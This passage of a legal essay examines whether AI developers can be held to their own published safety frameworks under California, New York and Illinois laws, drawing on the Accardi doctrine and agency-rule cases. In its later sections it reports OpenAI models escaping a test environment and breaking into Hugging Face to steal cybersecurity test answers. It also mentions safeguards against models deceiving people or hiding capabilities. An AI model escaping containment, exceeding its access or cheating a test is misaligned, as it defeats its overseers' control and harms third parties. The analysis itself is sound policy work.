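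The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send a redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency.

The Illinois law penalizes a company for failing to have an audit, but not for a bad audit in itself. The audits will be useful mainly as evidence. In Accardi's second case, the only witnesses to how the Board had decided were its own members. In Illinois, an outside auditor will examine the company's records, though the company chooses and pays the auditor.

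The Illinois Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and developers must register with the emergency management agency from that day, but they don't have to write and comply with a framework until January 1, 2028. The penalty section has no such delay. It applies to a developer that fails to comply with "its own frontier AI framework", and the Act's definition of a framework is broad enough to include one that a company wrote for California. Read literally, this would let the Attorney General sue in 2027 over a breach of that framework. A court would more likely read the penalty together with the duty and make the state wait until 2028.

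### Enforcement so far

Of the three laws, only California's is in force, so only California has had a chance to use its law. In August 2026 its Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation into an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, at the end of September. He sued the company on November 15. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

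To prove a breach of the compliance duty, the state would have to identify a commitment in OpenAI's framework and show that OpenAI did not keep it. Showing that its safeguards were inadequate would not be enough by itself, because a company with poor safeguards might still have kept every commitment in its framework. A company could also breach the duty despite having good safeguards.

### Federal preemption

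Congress could still preempt all three laws, meaning override them with a valid federal statute, but by late November 2026 it had not passed a statute preempting state AI laws. The main attempts over the previous year came from the executive branch, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). An executive order of December 2025 directed the US Attorney General to form a task force to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed policy statement under which federal regulation would preempt conflicting state AI laws, such as Colorado's.

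The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the Commission has the authority to do this. The executive order supports the group's view of the president's powers, since it sets up a task force to challenge state laws, which would be unnecessary if an order could cancel them. Colorado might have produced a test case, but it replaced its law in May, before any court ruled on the lawsuits over it by the Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

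The leading bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Their earlier draft, proposed in June, would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would bar "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, which are most of what the three state laws cover.

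In November, however, Trahan called for "floor preemption", which would preserve state laws that are more protective than the federal one. Democrats take control of the House in January, which may improve the chances of that version. Somebody would then have to decide which state laws are more protective, and a duty to comply with a self-written framework is hard to rank because how much it protects depends on what the company wrote.

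### A duty stated outright

In Accardi's case, the Supreme Court inferred the duty from the regulations themselves, without citing any statute that required the Attorney General to obey them. A judge in California doesn't need to infer the duty, because the statute requires developers to "comply with" their frameworks and penalizes them if they don't. A developer therefore cannot use the argument that the lower courts accepted in John Service's case, that an official with discretion cannot limit it by making a rule. The parties will instead argue about what the framework required and whether the company did it.

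The explicit wording also limits the duty to the companies the legislature named. Courts have applied the Accardi principle to many agencies and even to a committee of Congress. But a developer with $400 million in annual revenue could publish a framework and ignore it without breaching the compliance duty in any of the three states. All three states would still forbid that developer from making materially false statements about how it manages catastrophic risk from its frontier models, but their civil penalties for such statements apply only to large frontier developers.

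## Why a rule can bind the body that wrote it

The Supreme Court has never settled why an agency's own rules bind it when no statute requires it to follow them. Its opinions contain hints of the three theories Merrill identified, but some of the leading cases include no theory. In *Wilkinson v. Legal Services Corp.* (1998), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia traced the doctrine through more than a century of precedent and concluded that it had become "well settled" only because judges kept repeating it.

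Judges have mostly looked for the doctrine's source in the constitutional right to due process, the APA, or the force of law that legislative rules carry. A doctrine based on the Constitution would cover Congress and state universities, while one based on the APA would cover neither. The source also affects which documents are binding, whether Congress could abolish the doctrine by statute, and whether it could ever apply to a private company.

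### Due process

One explanation for the doctrine is the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the federal government to deprive anyone of "life, liberty, or property, without due process of law". Justice Clark gave this explanation some support in *Accardi* when he wrote that a new hearing would give Accardi the "due process required by the regulations". Justice Marshall argued for it openly 25 years later, in his dissent in *Caceres*. He thought the doctrine expressed a judgment, "central to our concept of due process", that rules of law bind officials as much as private citizens.

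If Marshall was right, the doctrine applies to every part of government, which would explain how the Court could use it against a congressional committee in *Yellin*. It would also mean that Congress could not repeal the doctrine by ordinary statute, and that people could sue state agencies in federal court for breaking their own rules.

In the late 1970s, the Supreme Court heard the case of a medical student who complained that a state university had dismissed her without following its own evaluation procedures. The Court replied in a footnote that *Accardi* and *Service* set out principles of federal administrative law, not constitutional law, and so do not bind the states.

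Due process also fits the facts of the main cases poorly. The State Department could dismiss John Service for any reason, so he had no property right in his job, yet the Court enforced the department's rules for him. In 1983 the Court rejected an argument that a state's voluntary procedural rules created a right the Constitution protects, which weakens the similar claim that the department's rules gave Service such a right. Judges applying the Due Process Clause also decide for themselves how much procedure fairness requires, whereas in the Accardi cases they enforced whatever procedure the agency had written.

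The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia also noted the odd result that would follow if every breach of an agency's regulations violated the Constitution. An agency would commit a graver wrong by ignoring a rule it never had to make than by ignoring an Act of Congress.

### The Administrative Procedure Act

A less ambitious explanation rests on the APA, which directs courts to set aside agency action that is "not in accordance with law". Krent (1997), in *Reviewing Agency Action for Inconsistency with Prior Rules and Regulations*, takes "law" to include the law that agencies make. On this reading, an official who breaks a regulation has acted unlawfully in the same sense as one who breaks a statute. As is usual under the APA, the court cancels the decision unless the error did no harm. The doctrine applies only to federal agencies, and Congress can narrow it by amending the APA.

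The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) is a practical basis for a lawsuit today, but the doctrine cannot have started there. *Arizona Grocery* and *Bridges* predate the APA, and Accardi sued by habeas corpus rather than under the APA. Service and Vitarelli apparently did invoke it, but the Court decided both cases based on *Accardi*, not the Act. *Yellin* concerned Congress, which the APA does not cover.

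Justice Frankfurter, writing separately in *Vitarelli*, called the doctrine a "judicially evolved rule of administrative law", which is probably the most accurate description of its origin. Judges began developing the rule before Congress passed the APA, and for decades afterwards they applied the rule with little attention to the Act.

The APA could weaken the doctrine, because it exempts from judicial review decisions that are "committed to agency discretion by law". In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had dismissed an employee after he disclosed that he was gay. A statute let the agency's Director dismiss anyone whenever he thought it "necessary or advisable" in the interests of the United States, almost the same wording as the McCarran Rider in Service's case. The Supreme Court held that courts could review the dismissal only for violations of the Constitution.

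An appeals court had found that the CIA's regulations did not limit the Director, so the justices did not have to decide whether binding regulations would have made a difference. The CIA conceded that they would, but its concession does not settle the question for other agencies. Service might find it harder to win today if he could rely only on the APA.

### The force of law

Clark's most direct reason in *Accardi* was that the regulations had the force of law. On this account, a legislative rule binds everyone it covers, including the agency, until somebody changes it. The Justice Department's *Agency Rules as Constraints on the Exercise of an Agency's Statutory Discretion* (1983) takes this view and concludes that an agency must keep following its existing rule until it amends or revokes the rule, even if Congress amends the statute to give the agency more discretion than the rule allows.

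This also helps explain how anyone can bind themselves. A person who resolves to exercise every morning can cancel the resolution whenever they like. But different people run an agency over time, and those in charge today have to obey the law their predecessors made.

*Self-Imposed Agency Deadlines* (Mastrodimos, 2023) shows how much an agency's own rule can matter when a new administration takes over. In December 2016, shortly before Donald Trump took office, the Energy Department issued final energy-efficiency standards for several products. One of the department's existing rules gave the public 45 days to report technical errors and then required the department to publish the standards within 30 days. The new administration held them back, saying it was still reviewing them. In 2019, a federal appeals court ruled that the department had a duty to publish the standards, and the department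 soon did so, although its leaders disliked them.

Merrill bases his own restatement of the doctrine on the force of law. He would use the ordinary criteria for legislative rules to decide which rules bind an agency, and the APA and the Due Process Clause to decide how courts enforce them. The three sources need not compete, since the force of law can explain why a rule binds and the other two can explain what a court may do about a breach. Merrill also drew on the tests for *Chevron* deference, the courts' practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024, but legislative rules still have the force of law.

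This account does not explain why courts have also enforced rules that were not legislative. In *Morton v. Ruiz* (1974), the Bureau of Indian Affairs had refused assistance to a man because he did not live on a reservation, a condition that appeared only in its unpublished manual. The Supreme Court ruled against the Bureau because another unpublished Bureau rule required it to publish such conditions. The federal appeals court in Washington relied on the same reasoning in *Massachusetts Fair Share v. Law Enforcement Assistance Administration* (1985), a dispute over a federal grant. The court traced the doctrine to "fair play" and a dislike of unjust discrimination, and said it was not limited to formal regulations.

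Courts still disagree about whether internal manuals bind the agencies that write them. *Manual Override?* (Gray, 2014) describes the case of Winston Moore, who applied for disability benefits after badly injuring his leg in 1988. Under the Social Security Administration's manual, his case should have gone to a new judge after the second round, but the same judge heard it a third time and turned him down again. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, refused to consider the breach because the manual lacked the force of law.

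The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, accepts that the manual lacks the force of law but still sends a case back if the breach caused prejudice, meaning harm to the person complaining. Gray prefers this approach, partly because the protections in such manuals often benefit the public. But a court that follows it needs a reason other than the force of law to hold the agency to the manual.

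Force of law is still the best explanation of the central cases. The Supreme Court has repeatedly said that an agency's duty lasts as long as the regulation does, which makes sense if the duty comes from the regulation. A constitutional duty of fairness would not obviously disappear when an agency repealed a rule. Fair play explains the manual cases better, but it gives a judge little guidance on which of an agency's many documents to enforce.

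### The penalty for having standards

Krent objects that the courts' approach gives agencies the wrong incentives. Courts often decline to review an agency that has no standards, but review it once it adopts some. Krent calls this a "perplexing anomaly", since outsiders have most reason to watch the agency that has no standards.

He contrasts two cases from 1985. In *Heckler v. Chaney*, death row prisoners wanted the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of drugs in lethal injections, which nobody had tested them for. The Supreme Court refused to review the agency's decision not to act, because it thought the agency was better placed to set its own priorities. In *Cardoza v. CFTC*, a commodities regulator had refused to review a penalty imposed by an exchange. The regulator's own regulation left such decisions to its discretion and listed factors that it "may consider". A federal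 appeals court treated even this list as a standard and reviewed the refusal, though the regulator won.

Like Metzger and Stack, Krent worries that agencies will respond by withdrawing rules or writing none. The public would then know less about how agencies make decisions, and agency leaders would have less control over their staff. He adds that fear of lawsuits could discourage an agency from changing a policy that no longer serves the public. He also worries that judges can end up making policy when they interpret an agency's old rules.

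Agencies have a real incentive to avoid writing binding rules, but it does not seem overwhelming. Magill found that agencies routinely limit their own discretion. One reason, according to Mastrodimos, is that an agency may want its commitments to be credible. If companies believe an agency will have to act by a certain date, they may comply before it takes action against them. The threat of court review makes such a commitment more believable, so it may encourage some rules while discouraging others, though the discouraged ones are hard to count.

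The law requires large AI developers to have a framework, so Krent's worry applies to what they write in it. His preferred solution would work less well for them than for agencies. He tentatively suggests that courts should ask whether an agency departed from its earlier policy on purpose, after considering the issues. If it did, he would leave the decision to the political process, in which Congress and the president can hold the agency to account. But a deliberate breach of a safety framework is, if anything, more worrying than an accidental one, and voters cannot remove a company's chief executive who knowingly skips a promised safety test.

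### A corporation that Congress called private

The *Wilkinson* case tested how far the doctrine extends beyond ordinary agencies. Congress set up the Legal Services Corporation in 1974 as a non-profit to fund civil legal aid, and declared that it was not a department, agency or instrumentality of the federal government. In 1989 the Corporation hired David Wilkinson, a former attorney general of Utah, as its first inspector general. He quarrelled with the staff and the board over his powers, and in February 1991 ten of the eleven directors voted not to renew his contract, with one abstaining.

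The corporation's personnel manual provided for an evaluation after 90 days, another every year, and a plan to help employees whose work fell short. Wilkinson had received none of these. An employee in his position at a private company would normally sue for breach of contract, arguing that the manual was part of the employment agreement. Wilkinson relied only on due process and the Accardi doctrine, so the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia had to decide whether either could apply to a corporation that Congress had called private.

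Judge Joyce Hens Green held that both could. For the Accardi claim, she first had to find that the Legal Services Corporation was part of the government for constitutional purposes, whatever Congress had called it. In a 1995 case about Amtrak, the passenger railway, the Supreme Court had held that a corporation is part of the government if the government creates it by special law to pursue public aims and keeps permanent power to appoint most of its directors. The Legal Services Corporation easily met this test. The president appointed its whole board, and Congress provided nearly all its money.

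Green also had to find that the corporation's rules could be law. She described the Accardi doctrine as a hybrid, in which the principle that officials must obey the law comes from the Due Process Clause, but a person who sues over a broken rule is enforcing that rule and not the Constitution. The doctrine therefore applies to a government-created corporation only if Congress has given it power to make law. Congress had given this corporation a general power to make rules. Without that power, Green wrote, its personnel policies would have had no more public authority than those of any other private employer.

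Wilkinson still lost, because the current manual stated that it gave employees no rights and the corporation had never applied the evaluation procedures to its top executives. Green also found that the board would have let him go whatever the result of an evaluation. Wilkinson's claim also conflicted with his own position while in office, when he had insisted that the manual was neither a law nor a regulation and that his staff would follow only the parts he agreed to.

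Green's hybrid account fits more of the cases than any single theory does. It covers *Yellin*, and it doesn't treat every broken regulation as a constitutional violation. Its weak point is how it defines law. For rules an agency had not formally issued, Green asked whether the agency intended them to be binding. That test leaves much of the decision to the agency the doctrine is supposed to restrain. The ruling also came from a single trial judge, so other courts are free to disagree with it.

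### AI companies in state court

An ordinary AI company meets neither of Green's conditions. No legislature created OpenAI or Anthropic to carry out public policy, and no president appoints their directors. The Due Process Clause restrains only government, and the APA applies only to federal government bodies. The company also cannot make law for anyone else.

Arguably, California has given developers something like an agency's power to make binding rules, since it orders them to write rules and penalizes them for breaking them. This brings a framework closer to a legislative rule than to an ordinary company policy. But a legislative rule can bind the public as well as the agency, whereas a framework binds only the developer, and only because the statute requires compliance. If California repealed that requirement, the framework would become a voluntary policy again, unless another law or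 a contract made it enforceable. Contract law is unlikely to help most of the people a framework protects, because they have no agreement with the developer.

The compliance duty therefore has to bind developers to their frameworks, as due process, the APA or the force of law binds agencies to their rules. A legislature also has more control over this duty than it would over a constitutional one. The New York and Illinois legislatures created the duty, so they could decide who enforces it and bar individuals from suing under their laws.

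A limited search found no court decision or academic article that applies the Accardi doctrine to an AI developer's safety framework. A state judge applying a state statute to a private AI developer would not have to follow *Accardi*, because it is a federal rule about government agencies. The judge might still find its reasoning persuasive, particularly if the state's own courts also hold agencies to their own rules.

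New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, held in *Frick v. Bahou* (1982) that an agency's properly issued rules bind the agency as well as anyone else they affect. A state commission had graded an examination in a way that broke its own regulations. The court ruled against the commission in a single paragraph, citing an earlier New York case and no constitutional provision.

Lower courts in New York have applied the principle to less formal documents. In *Lehman v. Board of Education*, an appeals court held New York City's school board to a circular from the schools chancellor on how to decide whether to keep probationary special education teachers. The court called the circular "quasi-legislative" because it set out how officials had to make future decisions. But such a document binds an agency only while it is in force. In *Henn v. Perales* (1992), a woman applied for benefits while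 favourable interim guidelines were in effect, but the state withdrew the guidelines before deciding her case. The court held that she could not rely on them.

These decisions do not bind a California judge, who would look first to that state's own cases on agencies and their rules. In both states, the agency cases are most likely to help a court assess any excuse a developer offers for a breach.

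One likely excuse for not following a safety framework is that one of its tests no longer suited the model the company was about to release. In *Severino v. Ingraham* (1977), a New York commissioner made much the same argument after he set a rate without following his own regulation. He claimed that the regulation's procedures were wrong for the situation, but not that the regulation was unreasonable. The court answered that, if so, the regulation "should have been amended, not ignored".

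## Which provisions bind and which only describe

Nobody in *Severino* doubted that the commissioner's regulation bound him. Many agency documents are harder to classify because they tell officials what to do but never went through the procedure for making a regulation. A court must first decide whether such a document can bind the agency at all and, if it can, whether the sentence at issue requires anything.

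Legislative rules easily pass the first test because they have the force of law, although in *American Farm Lines* (1970) the Supreme Court let an agency relax some of its procedural rules. The cases conflict on whether guidance passes.

### Two manuals in the Supreme Court

The best Supreme Court authority for enforcing a manual is *Morton v. Ruiz* (1974), which concerned an unpublished residence condition on assistance from the Bureau of Indian Affairs. Ruiz had sought assistance after moving from his reservation in Arizona to a nearby Indian community. The Bureau's manual required it to publish such conditions. As the federal appeals court in Washington recounted in *Massachusetts Fair Share v. Law Enforcement Assistance Administration*, the Supreme Court held that the Bureau "must comply, at a minimum, with its own internal procedures" before turning away people who otherwise qualified.

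That sentence supports enforcing manuals in general, but the case itself is weaker support because the manual largely repeated the APA's requirement that agencies publish rules of this kind.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Schweiker v. Hansen* (1981) points the other way. In June 1974 Hansen asked Connelly, a Social Security employee, whether she could receive a benefit, and he wrongly told her that she could not. Under the agency's Claims Manual, he should have recommended that she file a written application anyway, but he did not. When Hansen eventually applied, she received benefits for the previous twelve months, the most the statute allowed. She also sought the benefits she would have received if she had applied on the day she spoke to Connelly, arguing that his mistakes should stop the government from holding the missing application against her.

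The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against her. It described the Claims Manual as a 13-volume handbook for thousands of employees that "has no legal force" and does not bind the agency. The Court worried about the consequences if one employee's minor breach could oblige the government to pay, because agencies issue so many instructions and so many people ask them questions.

The two decisions are easier to reconcile than their language suggests. Ruiz wanted to stop the Bureau from using a condition it had never announced, while Hansen wanted money that the statute did not allow without an application. A court can hold an agency to its manual in a case like Ruiz's and still refuse to let the manual override an Act of Congress in a case like Hansen's. However, the Court in *Hansen* used broader language than it needed to, which covers any breach of the manual. According to Gray, several Supreme Court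 decisions of the 1970s and 1980s created a general impression that manuals bind neither the public nor the agency.

### A grant that needed two signatures

In *Massachusetts Fair Share*, decided four years after *Hansen*, the appeals court in Washington enforced procedures from a collection of documents, none of which was a formal regulation. The Justice Department's Law Enforcement Assistance Administration and ACTION, the federal volunteer agency, jointly ran a crime-prevention program. Massachusetts Fair Share applied for a grant to prevent arson in Boston through ten neighborhood organizations. Its proposal ranked fifteenth among thirty semifinalists, and the heads of the two agencies chose it as one of eleven finalists, provided that it could settle some minor financial and program issues.

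The Justice Department unit then kept investigating without ACTION. Nearly three months later, ACTION's director asked the head of the unit to sign the grant documents. The unit head instead wrote a rejection letter giving six reasons, and ACTION's director refused to sign it.

The court read the agencies' memorandum of agreement, their notice in the *Federal Register*, an internal memo on selecting projects and a guideline manual for applicants. The manual stated that the heads of both agencies "will approve or disapprove" applications, and nothing in the other documents let either agency decide alone. The court therefore reversed the rejection without considering whether any of the six reasons was good. It also cited earlier cases in which judges had enforced instructions in an agency's weekly bulletin, instructions reported in a press release, and even an agency's "usual practice".

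Under this approach, a document's effect on outsiders matters much more than its title. The two agencies had announced their procedure to applicants, who spent time and money relying on it, and following the procedure would not have forced anyone to break a statute. These are good reasons to treat the case differently from Hansen's, although the court's opinion does not mention *Hansen*.

### The Social Security manual

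The appeals courts' disagreement over the manual that Winston Moore relied on shows how the uncertainty matters in practice. The Social Security Administration introduced the Hearings, Appeals, and Litigation Law Manual (HALLEX) in 1990 to guide the officials who hear benefit claims. Under the provision Moore relied on, a case that the agency's Appeals Council sends back normally returns to the same judge, but it must go to someone else if that judge has already decided it after an earlier return.

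Gray reports that the Third Circuit agrees with the Ninth that the manual is unenforceable. In the Fifth Circuit, Moore could at least have argued that a third hearing before the same judge hurt his claim. He might still have lost, because it is hard to prove that another judge would have seen the evidence differently.

Gray thinks the split is "more of a mutual misunderstanding" than it looks, because no appeals court gives HALLEX the force of law. He points out that courts already give some weight to an agency's informal documents when the agency relies on them. Under *Skidmore* deference, for example, a judge gives an agency's view as much weight as its reasoning deserves. Gray would let claimants use the same documents against the agency. It seems unfair for an agency to rely on its manual in court and then dismiss it as mere guidance when a claimant does the same.

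Watson, writing shortly before Gray, reached the opposite conclusion in *Disability Claims, Guidance Documents, and the Problem of Nonlegislative Rules* (2013). According to Gray, Watson would sort the manual's provisions into the APA's categories and concludes that courts should not enforce them. The manual's description of itself gives this view only limited support, because it refers to "guiding principles" and "guidance" but also states that the manual "defines procedures for carrying out policy".

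A limited search found no later ruling that ended the disagreement. The Social Security Administration's *Hearings, Appeals and Litigation Law manual (HALLEX)* is still in use, and its contents page lists a revision from March 2025. A claimant's chance of enforcing it may therefore still depend on where they live.

### "Will", "may" and disclaimers

Even a binding document contains sentences that require nothing. "Shall", "must" and "will" usually express a command, while "may" leaves a choice. The Social Security Administration (2015) used both kinds of wording in a HALLEX provision on claimants who have applied more than once. The provision told judges that in certain cases they "will" state in their decision that an earlier ruling is final. If a claimant only hinted at wanting an old claim reopened, the judge "may but is not required to" discuss the point, so leaving it out does not break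 the manual.

Many provisions are less clear, such as those that use "should" or describe what officials normally do. In *Doe v. Hampton* (1977), which *Massachusetts Fair Share* cites, the appeals court in Washington sent a case back for a decision on whether guidelines in the federal personnel manual were mandatory or "precatory" (expressing only a wish). But permissive wording doesn't always prevent a court from reviewing a decision. In the commodities case that Krent discusses, a list of factors that the regulator "may consider" was enough of a standard for a court to review the regulator's decision.

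An agency can also add a disclaimer stating that a document creates no rights. The Legal Services Corporation's personnel manual had one, and it helped defeat David Wilkinson's claim. For rules that an agency has not formally issued, Judge Green held that the test is whether the agency intended to be bound. Under that test, a disclaimer is strong evidence that it did not. But an agency can then insist that its staff follow a manual while preventing everyone else from enforcing it. In *Yellin*, the Supreme Court was less willing to accept a committee's view of its own rules, and looked instead at whom the rules protected.

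### A statute that covers the whole document

The California Legislature required large AI developers to comply with their whole safety frameworks, and it did not distinguish parts that resemble regulations from parts that resemble a staff manual. A state judge therefore does not need to ask whether a framework has the force of law, so the debate over guidance matters little here.

The same reasoning should defeat a general disclaimer, such as a sentence stating that the company's framework creates no legal obligations. The disclaimer might help against a customer who claims that the framework is a contract, but it should not help against the Attorney General, because the obligation comes from the Legislature and does not depend on whether the company meant to be bound. A narrower statement might still affect how a judge reads part of the framework. If the company labels a chapter "long-term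 goals", a judge would probably hesitate to treat its contents as promises.

The parties must then argue about wording, which is unusually awkward under California's law. The law requires a document that "describes how" the developer approaches ten subjects, and then requires the developer to comply with it. Nobody can comply, in the ordinary sense, with a description. For example, a framework's statement that "our safety committee reviews every model before release" is grammatically a report of what the committee does.

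When a framework describes a company's practice in the present tense, the most sensible reading is that the company must continue the practice for as long as the sentence remains in the framework. Otherwise a developer could escape the compliance duty through its choice of tense. A framework may also include passages that impose no duty, such as an explanation of why biological weapons are dangerous or an account of how the company developed its tests.

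### Four provisions of OpenAI's framework

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as it stood in the first half of 2026, shows how much provisions of one document can differ. The framework rates dangerous capabilities as "High" or "Critical", the highest level. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI promised not to release a model rated High without first putting safeguards in place. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has ...* (Nolan, 2026) described what OpenAI promised to do about Critical models and how it defined that level for cybersecurity. Nolan called the framework a voluntary commitment, but by then SB 53 had been in force for more than six months.

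| Type of provision | OpenAI's provision | What a breach would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Firm commitment | No release of a High model before safeguards are in place | OpenAI rates a model High and releases it without safeguards |
| Conditional commitment | A halt to further development if a model reaches Critical, until OpenAI has specified standards for safeguards and security | A model reaches Critical and OpenAI keeps developing it without having specified the standards |
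| Statement of intention | Efforts to help other cybersecurity teams defend against similar threats | OpenAI makes no real effort |
| Description | The definition of Critical for cybersecurity | None by itself, but misapplying the definition could lead to a breach of the promise to halt |

The promise about High models is also conditional, since it applies only to models with that rating. It belongs with the firm commitments because OpenAI itself assigns and announces the rating, which settles whether the promise applies. People can still dispute whether the safeguards are the right ones, as they did over GPT-5.3-Codex.

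The promise to halt is harder to enforce because it depends on what a model can do. It is unclear whether the duty begins when a model reaches the relevant capability or only when OpenAI concludes that it has. In the second case, OpenAI could postpone the duty by postponing the assessment. The condition for ending the halt is also weaker than it looks. Development must stop until OpenAI has "specified" the standards its safeguards would have to meet. Read literally, this condition would let work resume once OpenAI had written the standards down, although the framework separately called for safeguards during development.

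The Attorney General could show that OpenAI had breached a promise to make "efforts" if it did nothing at all, but would struggle to show that it should have done more. A sentence such as "we aim to consult outside experts" would be similarly hard to enforce, because the company could consult nobody for a year and still claim that it had aimed to.

The definition of Critical may matter more than any of the promises. A model counts as Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal.

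In July 2026 two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Several AI safety experts told Nolan that this looked Critical. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, agreed but thought OpenAI might be able to dispute this, because the definition refers to flaws "of all severity levels" and the models might not have used any of the most severe kind. OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the models met the definition. It said it was conducting a thorough review with outside advisers and would publish a technical report.

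The experts have a reasonable case, particularly under the part of the definition about new attacks, which does not mention severity. But the models' attack may not have been new in the relevant sense, and Hugging Face may not have been a well-defended target. The company that wrote the definition also has most of the evidence about what its models did.

### Procedures that the company keeps to itself

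A framework may refer to internal procedures that the public cannot read. Suppose it promises that a safety group will approve each release "under its review procedures", and those procedures require reports from two reviewers. If the group approves a model after reading only one report, the company has probably broken its framework, because it promised a review under those procedures. If the framework had stated only that the group "has review procedures", the missing report would probably not be a breach, because the company would have described its procedures without promising to use them.

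*Ruiz* supports the first conclusion by analogy. The Supreme Court held the Bureau to an instruction in its own manual even though the manual was unpublished.

An internal policy that the framework does not mention is probably outside the compliance duty, because the California Legislature ordered developers to comply with the same document they must write and publish. California allows companies to redact the published version to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The company must describe the character of what it removed and give its reasons, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. But a redacted commitment is still part of the framework, and nothing in the section excuses a company from following it.

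Finding out what the internal procedures require is harder. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026), filed in November over the Hugging Face attack, alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If that is accurate, the state would struggle to prove that OpenAI breached any procedure it had not published. The auditors that Illinois will require should have a better chance of finding such a breach, since they will have access to the company's records.

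### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first public accusation that a company had broken its framework in violation of SB 53 came about six weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. In the model's safety report, OpenAI said this was the first launch it had treated as High for cybersecurity, "activating the associated safeguards", but that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold.

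The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had left out safeguards against misalignment that its framework required. These safeguards are supposed to prevent a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, and that the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High cyber capability with "long-range autonomy". This is the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI said that its tests and its own experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, and that it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

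Both sides apparently accepted that the provision was mandatory whenever it applied, but they disagreed about what triggered it. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the meaning in the safety report. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before it released the model.

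If the framework were an agency regulation, courts might defer somewhat to OpenAI's reading. Under *Auer* deference, judges often accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of its own unclear rule. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), the Supreme Court limited this deference to rules that remain genuinely ambiguous after a judge has tried every ordinary method of interpretation, and to readings that reflect the agency's fair and considered judgment. A court would have reason to question whether an explanation published alongside the disputed decision reflects that kind of judgment.

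Contract law often takes the opposite approach and reads an unclear term against the party that wrote it. That seems the better model for a safety framework. Courts usually justify deferring to an agency on the ground that Congress gave it the job of making policy and filling gaps in its rules. California told developers to write frameworks, but it did not ask them to decide whether they had complied. A developer could easily have written a clearer sentence, and it should not gain from failing to.

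The critics seem to have the stronger case, based on the wording as reported. Nolan's July summary of the framework lists protection against deceptive behavior among the consequences of a High rating, and reports the autonomy condition only as OpenAI's argument. However, the summary also ties this protection to heavy use of the model inside the company, which could give OpenAI a separate defense. A judge might also be reluctant to penalize a company for breaking an unclear rule, although that reluctance makes most sense when someone other than the company wrote the rule.

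OpenAI's position is also weak because, by its own admission, it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, less advanced model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI had cautiously treated the model as High in cyber capability without definitive evidence, yet it took the lack of a clear demonstration of autonomy as a reason to leave the safeguards out. A framework can validly set different standards of proof for different capabilities, but it should state them before the company has to apply them.

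When Nolan asked the Attorney General's office about the allegation in February, it would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. A limited search turned up no later official finding about GPT-5.3-Codex. The formal investigation that began in August concerned the Hugging Face attack, though the California Attorney General also said the state was monitoring the whole industry's compliance with California law.

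The lawsuit that followed is only partly about OpenAI's own rules. The Attorney General's announcement is dated November 15, but *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the state filed the case on Monday, November 16. The complaint's title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance statute, but not SB 53, though the complaint does allege that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful business practices as well as misleading ones, so a breach of SB 53 could in principle support a claim under it. OpenAI's spokesperson told reporters that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

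The state also argues that OpenAI misled the public when it described its monitoring as robust and its test environments as secure. To win on that point, the state would have to show only that these descriptions were misleading, not that they were commitments.

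## Relaxed rules, harmless breaches and good-faith mistakes

An agency that has broken one of its own binding rules can defend itself in court by arguing that the rule existed only for the agency's convenience, that the breach made no difference, or that it had a good reason. Courts often accept the first two arguments but have been less willing to accept the third.

AI developers will probably try all of these excuses. Suppose a company promises in its safety framework to complete six named evaluations of every new model before releasing it, and to have a safety committee review the results. The company completes only five. The sixth measures how much the model would help a person with little training to make a biological weapon, and the outside experts who run it cannot start for another three weeks. The committee approves the model based on the five results, the company releases it on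 schedule, and nothing bad happens. The company has broken its promise, but it is less clear whether it has an excuse.

### Rules for the agency's own convenience

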